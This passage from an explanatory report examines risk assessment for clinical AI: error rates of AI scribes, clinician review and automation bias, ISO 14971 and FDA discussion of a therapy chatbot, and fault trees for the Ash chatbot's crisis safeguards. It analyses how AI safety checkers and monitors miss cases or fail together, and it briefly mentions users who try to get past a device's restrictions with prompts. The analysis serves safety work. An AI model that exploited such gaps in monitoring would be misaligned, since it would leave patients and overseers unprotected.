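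The wrong drug ranks fourth of the five failures only because its detection rating is based on a clinician usually noticing it. If she approves the note without reading it, detection becomes 5 in every row, the products become 30, 60, 30, 20 and 40, and the wrong drug moves up to second. Analysts using FMEA consider failures one at a time, so they can easily miss a common cause, such as a tired doctor, that weakens the protection against all five at once.

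A safer approach is to rank the failures by severity and likelihood first, as if nobody would check the note, and to examine the checking separately. Asgari and colleagues do roughly this, combining severity and likelihood in a grid and judging each error by the harm it could do if uncorrected. Their scale counts a single death as "major" and reserves "catastrophic" for harm to several patients. One bad note affects one patient, but a scribe can make the same kind of mistake in thousands of notes, so an analyst could defend rating a wrong drug as a 5.

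### How often the notes are wrong

Asgari and colleagues tested a 2023 version of GPT-4 in 18 experiments, most of which varied the prompt or the steps for producing the note. Each experiment used 25 consultations, mainly from a public set of mock primary care appointments. Fifty doctors checked the notes, two to each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The doctors looked for hallucinations, meaning statements in the note that the transcript did not support, and for omissions of relevant information.

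Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47 per cent) contained hallucinations. The doctors judged 84 of these (44 per cent) to be major, meaning that they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The notes wrongly left out 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts (3.45 per cent), and 286 of these omissions (16.7 per cent) were major. Major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one because omissions were much more common overall, although Asgari and colleagues emphasise that a single hallucination is more likely than a single omission to be major.

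Changes to the prompt had large effects. One new version included instructions to record important negative findings, always state whether the patient had drug allergies, preserve quantities and write "unknown" where information was missing. Over 25 notes, major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10. In another series, the model had to fill in fixed fields, and successive changes to the instructions cut major omissions from 61 to 0. But when the model had to extract a list of facts before writing the note, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47.

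The 25 notes had no major omissions, but by the 3/n rule the true rate could still be about 12 per cent of notes. The team also seems to have refined and scored its prompts on the same consultations, so results on new ones would probably be worse. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose prompts served as the baseline.

The paper's claim to have beaten human note-takers needs similar caution. It cites an earlier finding of 1 error and 4 omissions per human-written note, but compares this with only the major errors in its best AI notes. When minor omissions are included, the AI notes had about 3.4 omissions each with the allergy-rule prompt and about 2.2 with the best fixed-field version. Both figures are still lower than 4, but by a much smaller margin. In the team's own comparison, clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's and fewer omissions.

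In the most detailed measurement from 2026, Fox and colleagues put 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercially available scribes and obtained 565 notes. A language model listed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of these, and a third settled disagreements. The 618 findings that survived represent about 265 distinct errors by one count, and they affected 31.3 per cent of the notes. Two clinicians who checked samples without knowing the models' verdicts agreed with 32 of 33 findings.

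Access to patient records might have prevented the invented names, sexes and dates, but none of the scribes had it. Without those errors, the figure is 24.8 per cent. The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medication. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an allergy to aspirin, which doctors give urgently for a suspected heart attack.

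The measured error rate depends heavily on how strict the checker is. On a sample of 115 notes, the strict procedure found errors in 27.8 per cent. When Fox and colleagues told one of the same models to flag whatever a reasonable reviewer would want to correct, it found errors in 96.5 per cent. The two clinicians also judged that all 13 of the rejected candidate errors they saw were real, which suggests that the strict count is too low. A hospital that asks a supplier for an error rate should also ask how the errors were counted.

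Evidence from real appointments is thinner. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Fox et al.) describes a two-month pilot in 2024, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them. Omissions were the most common concern, reported in 18 per cent of the rated notes. The physicians were rating notes of their own consultations, so this figure excludes any omissions they overlooked.

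### What NHS England requires

NHS England published version 3 of its main guidance on scribes on 29 July 2026. An organisation that adopts one must:

- appoint a Clinical Safety Officer and identify the main risks, such as missing or incorrect information;
- write a safety case and keep a hazard log under DCB0160, the NHS safety standard for organisations that deploy health software, and obtain the supplier's own safety case under the matching standard, DCB0129;
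- ensure that users review and approve every output before anyone acts on it;
- train staff in using the product;
- monitor accuracy through audits of notes and reviews of incident reports, with data that it collects independently of the supplier.

According to SSLMCs, which advises general practices, the safety officer must be registered with a professional body and trained in DCB0160. Its guidance also lists over-reliance on the product as a risk to mitigate, so it belongs in the hazard log alongside wrong-drug errors.

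On the same day, NHS England told hospital boards in *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) that some scribes that only transcribe and summarise for a clinician's review are not medical devices. Fox and colleagues point out that this exemption depends on the clinician's review. They also note that NHS England wants organisations to obtain suppliers' error rates but provides no standard for measuring them.

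NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells clinicians to check every note, soon enough for "a meaningful review". Once they have signed it off, the organisation may delete the recording and transcript, unless it needs them to monitor the tool. Deletion protects patients' privacy but makes an audit much weaker. Without the recording, an auditor can see that a note is contradictory or implausible but has little chance of finding a symptom that the note left out. A hospital could resolve this by keeping the recordings of a random sample of consultations until it has audited the notes.

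### How many errors do clinicians catch?

Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) argue in *From authoring to editing* that review works as a safeguard only if the reviewer is competent at it and actually does it, and that the published evidence establishes neither. Studies of AI scribes in use have mostly measured time saved, workload and burnout, so estimates of how many errors clinicians catch have to come partly from studies of other kinds of automated advice.

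The most favourable figure for human checking comes from speech recognition. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical notes, reports that checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. A language model's mistakes may be harder to catch, because they usually appear in fluent, plausible sentences, whereas misrecognised words often produce nonsense that a reader notices.

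People do worse when the wrong answer looks reasonable. In a study cited in *Black Box Warning*, clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

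If clinicians missed errors in scribe notes at these rates, and each faulty note contained one error, the share of notes with errors would fall from 31.3 per cent to about 4 per cent at the speech-recognition rate, 8 per cent at the heart-trace rate and 25 per cent at the mammogram rate for inexperienced radiologists. This range is too wide to support a claim in a safety case. The mammogram rate is probably too pessimistic for most errors in notes, because a radiologist has to interpret an ambiguous image, while a doctor checking a note only has to remember details such as whether the patient's knees were swollen.

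*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists high workload, complex tasks, limited time and trust in the system as conditions that make people more likely to accept wrong advice. All of them are common in a busy clinic. Raka and colleagues cite an evaluation of 8,581 clinicians at five academic health centres, in which those who adopted a scribe saved an average of 13 minutes in the record system per eight hours of scheduled time. For a doctor who sees 20 patients in that time, an extra 40 seconds of checking per note would use up the whole saving. *For the record* reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, which would be 90 minutes for 20 patients.

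Clinicians also tend to trust a product more as it improves. Participants at a workshop held by Britain's medicines regulator, which Fox and colleagues cite, warned that clinicians check less once a scribe has proved reliable. A much better scribe could therefore leave patients no safer. For example, if 31 per cent of notes contain an error and alert doctors catch 90 per cent of them, errors remain in 3.1 per cent of notes. If a better product makes errors in only 5 per cent of notes, but doctors relax and catch only 30 per cent of them, errors remain in 3.5 per cent. These catch rates are invented for illustration.

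An audit can easily confirm that a clinician clicked to approve a note, but she could have clicked without reading it. The physicians' pilot also analysed how much of each note they had changed, but a low figure could mean either good drafts or careless checking. Planting errors in the drafts would be a more informative test. Raka and colleagues propose this for training students, who would take part in a simulated consultation, receive a draft with known mistakes, and learn how many they caught. A hospital could run the same exercise with its qualified staff and use the result for the detection ratings in its FMEA.

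### The case for review

The clinician has information that no other barrier has, because she took part in the consultation. If speech recognition drops the word "not", the note matches the transcript, and a program that compares them finds nothing wrong. The staff who review the telephone agent for cataract patients have the same difficulty, since they were not on the call and mostly work from the transcript. The clinician can remember what the patient said. She also knows whether she examined the patient, so if the note of a telephone call describes an examination, the error should be obvious to her if she reads it.

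The clinician's memory of the consultation makes her check more independent than most barriers around a language model, at least while that memory is fresh. If she leaves 15 notes until the evening, she will have to tell similar consultations apart, and the draft may be the clearest account she has. She would then be checking the note against a memory that the note helped to fill in. Signing each note before the next patient comes in would protect against this, but she would have to do the checking at the busiest time.

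Automated checkers are currently a poor substitute for clinicians, especially at catching omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed facts from some notes and added or altered facts in others, then asked language models to score each flawed note and its correct version. Guessing would give the flawed note the lower score in 50 per cent of pairs. The eight checker designs did so in 79 to 94 per cent of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50 to 63 per cent when a fact had been removed.

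Listing the facts in the transcript first and then looking for each one in the note helped detect omissions. One method based on this idea found 36.9 per cent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent of the correct ones. Another found only 24.6 per cent, but wrongly flagged just 2.7 per cent and named the missing fact each time. Either could be a useful second barrier, but would still miss most omissions. Clinicians might also benefit from writing down the diagnosis, the main symptoms and any new drug before opening the draft, so that they have a short list to compare it with, like an analyst who writes her own hazards first.

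The software can prevent some errors before the doctor reads the note. If the scribe is connected to the record system, as NHS England requires, it can take the patient's name, sex and current drugs from the record instead of inferring them from the conversation. It can also leave out the examination heading for telephone appointments. For allergies and new prescriptions, it could show each item beside the supporting words in the transcript and prompt the doctor to confirm it separately. She would still have to read the rest of the note for omissions, but she would have more time for that.

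## Generative medical devices and the estimated chance of harm

Some AI scribes fall outside the rules for medical devices because a clinician checks every note. A chatbot that treats depression at home has no such reviewer, so its maker would have to convince a regulator that the product itself is safe enough. Device makers usually organise that argument around the risk standard ISO 14971, which calls for estimates of how likely each harm is, and these are difficult to make for a product that can write almost anything.

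### From intended use to residual risk

Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, describe how the process works under European device law. Their example is a program that helps doctors find lung cancer on chest X-rays. In outline, its maker has to:

1. define the intended use (the disease, the patients, the users and the setting) and the misuse it can reasonably foresee;
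2. identify hazards, such as a missed tumour, and the hazardous situations that follow, such as a doctor relying on the result and sending the patient home;
3. estimate the severity and probability of each harm;
4. compare each risk with a policy on what is acceptable, and add controls where the risk is too high;
5. check that the controls work and create no new hazards, then weigh the remaining (residual) risk against the benefits;
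6. monitor the product in use and revise the estimates.

Analysts often split the probability in step 3 into P1, the probability that a hazard leads to a hazardous situation, and P2, the probability that the situation leads to harm. The probability of harm is P1 × P2.

Suppose that 1 scan in 100 shows a tumour, the program misses 1 tumour in 10, and doctors rely on the wrong result half the time. P1 per scan is then 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1 in 2,000. If the delay makes the cancer harder to treat in one in five of these patients, P2 is 0.2 and the probability of harm is 1 in 10,000 per scan. These values are invented, but a maker could measure most of them because the task is fixed, so the maker knows which patients to count, which scans to test and which doctors to observe.

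A language model's task can change with every request. Onitiu and colleagues imagine a version of the program that takes X-rays and patient notes and answers questions about them. The maker intends it for general practitioners who suspect lung cancer in patients aged 40 to 85. One doctor asks for a report on signs of cancer, as intended. Another pastes in notes and asks the model to rule out a lung abscess. The product is now being used for a disease that the maker never assessed, and the estimates for tumours don't measure how often it misses an abscess.

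Risk controls have a similar problem. If the model invents symptoms, the maker can train it further on the judgements of human reviewers, who will penalise obviously false statements. But they may miss an invented symptom that is a real sign of pneumonia and wrong only because this patient doesn't have it. Onitiu and colleagues argue that the extra training may mainly make the model better at discussing more lung diseases, which widens its use without stopping it from inventing symptoms.

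When makers cannot estimate a probability, they may rank a hazard by severity alone. This works poorly if they treat all invented statements as a single hazard, because that entry covers both a made-up cough and a missed cancer. Assuming the worst case makes the whole product look unacceptable, while assuming a mild one understates the most serious errors. Splitting the entry by the subject of the false statement would help, but the maker would then need to know which subjects doctors will raise.

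Onitiu and colleagues also worry that a model will learn new uses after its release. This seems less likely to cause trouble than they suggest, because a maker can keep a model fixed between updates. New uses probably arise more often when a user asks for something the model could already do at release.

Makers of generative medical devices have little detailed guidance. ISO/TS 24971-2 (2026) explains how to apply ISO 14971 to devices that use machine learning, but its scope, as published by the British standards body BSI, excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI.

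### FDA's hypothetical therapist

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has twice consulted its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about medical devices with generative AI, first in November 2024. FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), the briefing paper for the second meeting, describes these devices as products that create new content, "provide unbounded outputs for a set of inputs" and rely on general-purpose models that change quickly and may not be medical devices themselves.

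The 2024 committee wanted makers to describe the intended use, the limits placed on the model and the known ways it fails. It also wanted them to estimate how often the model hallucinates and how serious its errors are, and to try the product in a limited release before general use. This is sound advice, but a hallucination rate is only meaningful for a stated set of questions, so the estimate depends on how the maker describes the intended use.

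The second meeting, on 6 November 2025, was about mental health. FDA described a hypothetical chatbot, based on a large language model, that talks to the patient much as a human therapist would. A doctor prescribes it to adults with major depressive disorder who are not in therapy. The example patient is often tearful and has consistently refused therapy, but is willing to try software.

FDA staff gave three examples of hazards to analyse under ISO 14971: the device missing a crisis, misinterpreting symptoms or providing inadequate therapy. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that the committee's list included unsafe or invented advice, changes in performance after updates, bias repeated across many patients, and dependence on the device. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) adds that users may form an unhealthy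 attachment to a chatbot that seems human.

The members discussed several safeguards. A doctor would examine the patient before prescribing the device, partly to look for physical causes, and would agree a plan in case the symptoms got worse. The app could have a one-tap button for further help, including emergency services. It could also remind patients what it is for, and the label would include crisis information and warnings about overuse. The prescriber would receive data on how the patient used the device.

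The button is a useful barrier because it works even when the model fails to detect a crisis, though the patient has to press it. An automatic alert needs no action from the patient, but it fails if the software misses the signs. A product with both would have some protection if either failed.

Reminders and labels are weaker barriers. Diana Zuckerman, president of the research centre NCHR, told the committee that patients who avoid therapy are unlikely to heed warnings. The patient in FDA's example avoids therapy. Tom Maddox, who took part in the discussion, argued that reminders cannot overcome people's tendency to trust automated advice, and that regulators may need to limit what such systems can do. Alerts to clinicians are also only a partial solution, since clinicians often ignore frequent alerts, according to Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association.

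FDA then asked what would change if the maker widened the device's use. Each version removes part of the original specification:

| Version | What it removes | The committee's view |
|---|---|---|
| Sold without prescription to people with diagnosed depression | The prescriber | Only for mild symptoms, with proof of diagnosis and long-term safety data |
| Diagnoses and treats depression by itself | The clinician's diagnosis | Substantially riskier, because it must also rule out other illnesses and detect suicidal patients |
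| Diagnoses and treats several conditions related to sadness | The single condition | The highest risk of the three |
| Used by people aged 21 or under | The adult patient | Substantially riskier than for adults, and needs its own trials |

The committee became more cautious with each version sold without a prescription. This caution was justified because the prescriber is a barrier as well as part of the specification. She can exclude patients who are too ill for the device and follow up those who get worse. Without a prescriber, the software has to do both jobs, and the maker loses the information it would have used to estimate who is at risk.

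By the second meeting, FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices with AI, none of which used generative AI for a mental-health condition. A month after the first meeting, it published final guidance on predetermined change control plans, which let a maker get approval in advance for specified updates, as Armoundas and Singh (2026) note in *Total product lifecycle regulatory considerations and recommendations for generative AI-enabled medical devices*. By the second meeting, FDA had also drafted guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lives and was asking the public how to evaluate them after release. The briefing paper for the therapy device is explicitly not guidance, and the committee can only advise.

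A change control plan only partly suits a language model. The manufacturer can use the plan to specify how it will test a new version before release, but the plan doesn't cover users who ask the existing version to do something new.

### Working back from what the model can do

Onitiu and colleagues propose that makers first ask what a model can do within a broad type of task, such as answering medical questions, and which uses follow from that. The usual process starts with a stated intended use and then looks for its risks. Makers would still have to define, estimate, control and monitor risks, so the proposal adds to the existing process.

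The maker of the lung program first explores which questions the model can answer, how doctors need to phrase them, and where the answers would meet a clinical need. It then records, for each kind of question, which errors its controls can remove and which will remain. For example, an open question about risk factors for cancer and abscesses can lead to more varied mistakes than a narrow one about a single finding. Finally, the maker plans for problems that appear only in wide use, with live monitoring, perhaps a separate program that checks facts, and a definition of systematic misuse. It bases the final statement of intended use on these results.

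OpenAI's team did something similar when it tested Codex before listing its hazards. The approach is also attractive for the hypothetical therapist. A maker who starts from "treats depression in adults" may test only conversations about low mood. If the maker started from the model's abilities instead, they would find that it can also discuss medication doses, suggest a diagnosis or play the part of a dead relative, and they would have to decide whether to allow each.

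Onitiu and colleagues illustrate the proposal with an imagined product and have not tried it on a real one. Exploration also has no natural end, because a general model's abilities are about as hard to list as its outputs. Many makers build on another company's model, and Onitiu and colleagues acknowledge that those makers would need much better documentation from the supplier than they get now.

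### Enforcing a narrow use

The opposite course is to build the product for one use and little else. Patricia Arean, a former division director at the US National Institute of Mental Health, told FDA's committee that developers should build a therapy chatbot around a clearly defined target. She said they should also constrain the system or supervise it closely, and run a separate trial of any new therapeutic strategy that emerges. With a narrow use, the maker can specify the patients, choose a measure of success and count failures, all of which it must do to apply ISO 14971.

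A statement of intended use does not by itself limit how people use a product. A label saying that a chatbot is for adults with depression is information for the user, which is the weakest kind of remedy. A disclaimer does not exempt a maker from device rules either. Armoundas and Singh explain that labelling, claims and what the software does determine whether it is a medical device.

The software therefore has to enforce the restriction. In *Safety from the Systems to Patient Levels*, a presentation to the first FDA meeting, Bitterman (2024) lists controls that keep a device to its approved use. They include limits on who can log in and on which tasks, languages and types of input the device accepts, as well as protection against users who try to use prompts to bypass the model's restrictions. She also recommends regular audits of users' requests and warns that makers cannot rely on human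 oversight alone.

These controls vary in strength. A login that only a prescriber can issue works whatever the patient types, but a program that checks whether a request is on topic will make mistakes. If 10,000 patients each made one request a week outside the approved use, and the program wrongly accepted 1 in 50, the device would answer 200 such requests a week. A maker could reduce the number further by replacing generated replies with approved text, as the older clinical chatbots do, but the product would lose much of the flexibility that makes a language model appealing.

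A narrow use also fits some patients badly. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, whose team built a therapy chatbot called Therabot, warned FDA against rigid rules tied to one diagnosis or to prescriptions, because many patients have several conditions at once. Therabot was still narrow in another sense, since experts wrote its training examples by hand from an established form of therapy. In a randomised trial, its users' symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders improved strongly. Staff monitored all of the trial's messages in near real time and stepped in when necessary, so the trial is weaker evidence for a product without human monitors.

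The strongest objection to narrowing a device's approved use is that patients can still say anything to it. Someone who uses a chatbot for mild low mood may become suicidal, and the device must respond safely even if its label excludes suicidal patients. Refusing to discuss suicide would keep the device within its approved use but could leave the patient in danger.

A maker can combine the two approaches by exploring widely to find hazards and then permitting only a few uses. This order is probably best for a therapy device. The maker would test suicidal, confused and off-topic conversations as thoroughly as ordinary ones, but would allow the chatbot to treat only the condition covered by its trial evidence.

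### Fourteen models and a possibly suicidal user

A week after the second FDA meeting, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues published *Leveraging simulation to provide a practical framework for assessing the novel scope* (2025), an attempt to calculate P1 and P2 for a language-model chatbot that talks to a user who may be suicidal. Torous, a co-author, had taken part in the committee's discussion.

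They tested 14 open models from the Qwen, Gemma and LLaMA families, with between 270 million and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each model had to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, requests for therapy, and exchanges that had come to resemble therapy. The last two matter for a general chatbot because it may drift into treating a patient without authorisation.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the test material, and psychiatrists checked it. Larger models generally did better, with notable exceptions. The researchers used each model's false-negative rate, the share of true cases it missed, to help estimate the two probabilities. P1 ranged from 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, and P2 from 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 9.6 × 10⁻³.

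Multiplying the two lowest values and the two highest gives the widest possible range for the probability of harm:

lowest: 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ × 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻¹²

highest: 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ × 9.6 × 10⁻³ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁶

The second figure is about 1.8 million times the first. The true range for the 14 models could be narrower, because the extreme values of P1 and P2 may come from different models.

Miss rates alone cannot produce numbers this small. An analyst also has to assume how often suicidal people use the chatbot and how often a bad reply leads to harm. The following chain is a simplified illustration with invented values, and is not the study's own calculation:

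P1 = s × t × m₁ × m₂

P2 = m₃ × h

Here *s* is the share of conversations in which the user is suicidal, and *t* is the share of those in which the user asks for therapy. m₁ is the probability that the software misses the request, m₂ is the probability that it fails to detect that its replies have become therapy, and m₃ is the probability that it misses the signs of suicidal thoughts. *h* is the probability that the user then comes to harm as a result. If *s* is 1 in 1,000, *t* is 1 in 10, each miss rate is 1 in 10, and *h* is 1 in 100, then P1 is 1 in a million, P2 is 1 in 1,000, and the probability of harm is 1 in a billion per conversation.

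Multiplying m₁ by m₂ assumes that the two detectors fail independently, which is doubtful if the same model is used for both. If they always fail together, the probability that both fail is 0.1 instead of 0.01, and P1 is ten times higher.

### Per message, conversation or user

A probability of harm also needs a unit of exposure. The abstract of *Leveraging simulation* gives its ranges without one, and the expected number of harms depends heavily on which unit is used. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day. The highest product, 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, would mean about 900 harms a year if it applied to each conversation, or about 18,000 if it applied to each message and a conversation had 20 messages. The lowest product, applied to each conversation, would mean one harm in about 1,900 years.

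As with Waymo's crash rates, the average can hide a concentrated risk. In the invented example, only 1 conversation in 1,000 involves a suicidal user, so an overall risk of 1 in a billion is a risk of 1 in a million for conversations with those users. A regulator should probably ask for the risk in those conversations, because a maker could lower the overall figure by attracting more users who are not at risk.

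The assumed shares matter as much as the unit. If *s* is really 1 in 100, *t* is 1 in 2 and *h* is 1 in 10, the probability of harm rises 500-fold without any change to the software. Halving one of the miss rates only halves that probability. The shares don't depend on which model the maker uses, so they cancel out when it compares two models. The estimates are therefore much better evidence about which model is safer than about whether any of them is safe enough.

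The spread between the models does not measure the uncertainty about any one of them. Part of the spread may come from including very small models that nobody would choose for this job, and the estimate for a single good model could still be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

### Can synthetic patients supply the miss rates?

Gemini wrote neutral conversations well but often made errors in conversations about suicidal thoughts or therapy, which matter most here. The psychiatrists' check makes the test set more trustworthy, but it cannot add kinds of conversation that Gemini never wrote. Real patients may hint at their intentions, joke about them or deny them. If the synthetic patients express their intentions more clearly than real ones do, the measured miss rates will be too low.

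The estimate also depends on the mix of simulated patients. Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, ran 500 simulated conversations with a program that helps patients choose an antidepressant. The program's first guess at the medical concept a patient meant was right 81.9 per cent of the time when the simulated patients wrote like people with good health literacy, but only 47.6 per cent of the time when they wrote like people with limited health literacy, who might write "my morning pill for my nerves".

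The same program would therefore score about 78 per cent on a test with nine fluent patients for every one with limited literacy, but about 65 per cent on a test with equal numbers of each. Shawon and colleagues have not yet compared their simulated patients with real ones. GPT-4.1 powered both the simulated patients and the program, so the two may share weaknesses.

The miss rate can also change during a conversation. *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation* (Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues, 2026) is a larger, preregistered follow-up to the 14-model study by the same group. It inserted 400 clinician-checked statements, some of which expressed suicidal thoughts, up to 200 turns into therapy transcripts and synthetic conversations. Forty-nine models and eight clinicians then judged which statements were suicidal.

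The clinicians did equally well at the start and after 200 turns, with an average F1 score of 0.86. The models, including the larger and newer ones, got worse as the conversation went on. The content of the earlier conversation explained the decline better than its length did, and text designed to mislead the model caused the largest decline. Eight of the nine commercial models still scored higher than the clinicians after 200 turns. That result is better than the FDA committee's doubts about detecting suicidal patients would suggest, but picking out a statement is only part of assessing a patient.

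Kalinich and colleagues also found that repeating the instructions late in a therapy conversation recovered a median of 89 per cent of the lost performance, but only 38 per cent in the adversarial setting. To estimate risk, a maker should measure m₃ at several points in realistic conversations and use the value for the length and type of conversation its patients have, because a single value from short tests would understate the risk of long conversations.

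### Using the estimate in reverse

Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues reasonably present their first study as a way to make assumptions explicit and show where real evidence is needed. They do not suggest that it should replace a regulator's judgement. One practical use is to start with an acceptable risk and calculate how good the detector has to be to meet it.

In a simpler chain, harm requires a suicidal user, a missed warning and a bad outcome. Suppose the maker will accept harm in 1 conversation in 10 million. If 1 user in 1,000 is suicidal and 1 missed warning in 100 leads to harm, the detector may miss at most 1 per cent of cases. By the 3/n rule, the maker could support that with 300 suitable test cases and no misses. If 1 missed warning in 10 leads to harm, the limit falls to 0.1 per cent and the test needs 3,000 cases. The maker therefore needs better evidence about what happens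 after a missed warning before it can decide how large a test to run.

Simulation cannot provide that evidence, because a simulated user cannot come to harm. Studies of real patients might, but they have to separate the chatbot's effect from what would have happened anyway, and serious harms are rare. To show from experience alone that harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 10 million conversations, a maker would need about 30 million conversations without harm, and would have to find out what happened to the users afterwards.

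## A mental-health chatbot with two safeguards

Slingshot AI makes Ash, a mental-health chatbot available from an app store. Because Ash has real users, the company can look for missed warnings in real conversations as well as simulated ones. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) put Ash through four published safety tests and then checked 20,000 real conversations. The lead author and three of the other five authors work for Slingshot AI, so the results need outside confirmation. Aguilar (2026) reported in STAT that in January 2026, the month the paper appeared, the company told British users it was withdrawing Ash because of concerns about regulation.

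### Two routes to a crisis line

The company trained Ash's conversational model, a language model, on psychotherapy data with identifying details removed, and then on experts' annotations. If a user seems to be at risk of suicide or self-harm, the model's reply is supposed to include crisis resources, such as the American helpline 988.

At the same time, a separate classifier checks the user's messages in two stages. A fast screen converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and flags anything that might concern suicide or self-harm. The company tuned the screen to miss as little as possible, so it also flags many harmless messages. A slower language model, the verifier, then checks the flagged messages and rejects the false alarms. If it confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and ways to reach a person. The app also monitors the model's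 replies more closely for up to five turns.

The classifier has no access to the model's replies or internal state, so a mistake by the model cannot affect the classifier's output. The two can also respond differently. If a user mentions a suicide attempt from years ago, the model can continue the conversation while the banner still appears.

### The fault tree

The top event is that a user at risk receives no crisis resources. An AND gate joins the two failures this requires, which are that the model gives no resources and the classifier shows no banner. The classifier's failure has an OR gate beneath it, because the banner stays hidden if the screen misses the message or the verifier wrongly rejects it.

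Suppose that the model misses 5 per cent of users at risk, the screen misses 2 per cent, and the verifier rejects 3 per cent of the real cases it receives. These rates are illustrative. If all the failures are independent,

classifier fails: 1 − (1 − 0.02)(1 − 0.03) = 0.0494

both fail: 0.05 × 0.0494 ≈ 0.0025

About 1 in 400 users at risk would receive nothing, compared with 1 in 20 with the model alone.

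The verifier makes this result worse. Without it, the classifier would miss 2 per cent of cases and the top event would fall to 0.1 per cent. But the app would show the banner to many people who were not at risk, and some of them might learn to ignore it. Stamatis and colleagues did not measure false alarms, so we cannot tell from their study whether the verifier is worth the extra misses.

The tree also stops at the missing resources, which makes it an estimate of part of P1, with P2 still to come.

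### When one cause defeats both

The two safeguards may not fail independently. A message that uses slang or only hints at a plan may get past both, which is called a common-cause failure.

Suppose that a tenth of the classifier's misses come from messages that the model is certain to miss too, and that the model still misses 5 per cent of the rest:

shared cause: 0.1 × 0.0494 ≈ 0.0049

separate causes: 0.9 × 0.0494 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0022

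both fail: 0.0049 + 0.0022 ≈ 0.0072

The answer nearly triples, from 0.25 to about 0.72 per cent, even though nine-tenths of the classifier's misses are still independent of the model's.

The shared cause also limits how much improving the model can reduce failures. If the company halved the model's 5 per cent miss rate, then, assuming independence, failures would also halve. With the shared cause, the total would fall only from 0.72 to 0.61 per cent, and even a model that never missed an ordinary message would leave 0.49 per cent. The company would gain more by finding out which messages cause both safeguards to fail.

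Adding more layers doesn't remove the risk that a single cause will defeat them all. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) discusses defence in depth, the practice of relying on several protections in case some fail. If ten layers each failed one time in ten, and their failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in 10 billion cases. But if a single cause defeats all ten once in 1,000 cases, they fail together at least that often.

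Ash's design avoids some causes that could make both safeguards fail together. The company trained the classifier on real usage and the model mainly on therapy data, so a gap in one set of examples won't necessarily appear in the other. The classifier also reads the user's words directly instead of a summary written by the model. But both depend on the same words from the user, and the same company decided what both should treat as a risk.

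### How often language models fail together

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for joint failure that doesn't assume independence. If two checkers have error rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

both fail = p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁)] √[p₂(1 − p₂)].

The first term is the probability that both checkers fail if their errors are independent, and the second is the amount added by shared errors. Two checkers with error rates of 10 and 5 per cent fail together in 0.5 per cent of cases if their errors are independent, but in as many as 5 per cent if the weaker checker also makes every error the better one makes. With the illustrative rates for Ash, a correlation of only 0.1 gives 0.72 per cent, the same as in the example above.

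Measured correlations between language models are often higher than 0.1. Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 models to judge whether claims were true, and found an average correlation of about 0.25 between the models' errors on false claims. If the failures of Ash's two safeguards were that closely correlated, both would fail for 1.4 per cent of users at risk, nearly six times the rate if their failures were independent.

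Buying the second model from another company may not help much. When Gorbett and colleagues read models' internal activity to see which claims they accepted, pairs from different families were less correlated than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). But both models accepted nearly the same share of false claims, 8.9 per cent in mixed pairs and 9.8 per cent in same-family pairs, and with another way of reading the activity the mixed pairs did slightly worse. The models made many errors individually, so they would often have failed together even by chance. Correlation matters more when both checkers are accurate. With Ash's illustrative rates and a correlation of 0.25, the correlation accounts for more than four-fifths of the joint failures, so a maker with two good detectors has more reason to look for different ones than Gorbett's averages imply.

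Other measurements point the same way:

- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even when they came from different companies.
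- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.
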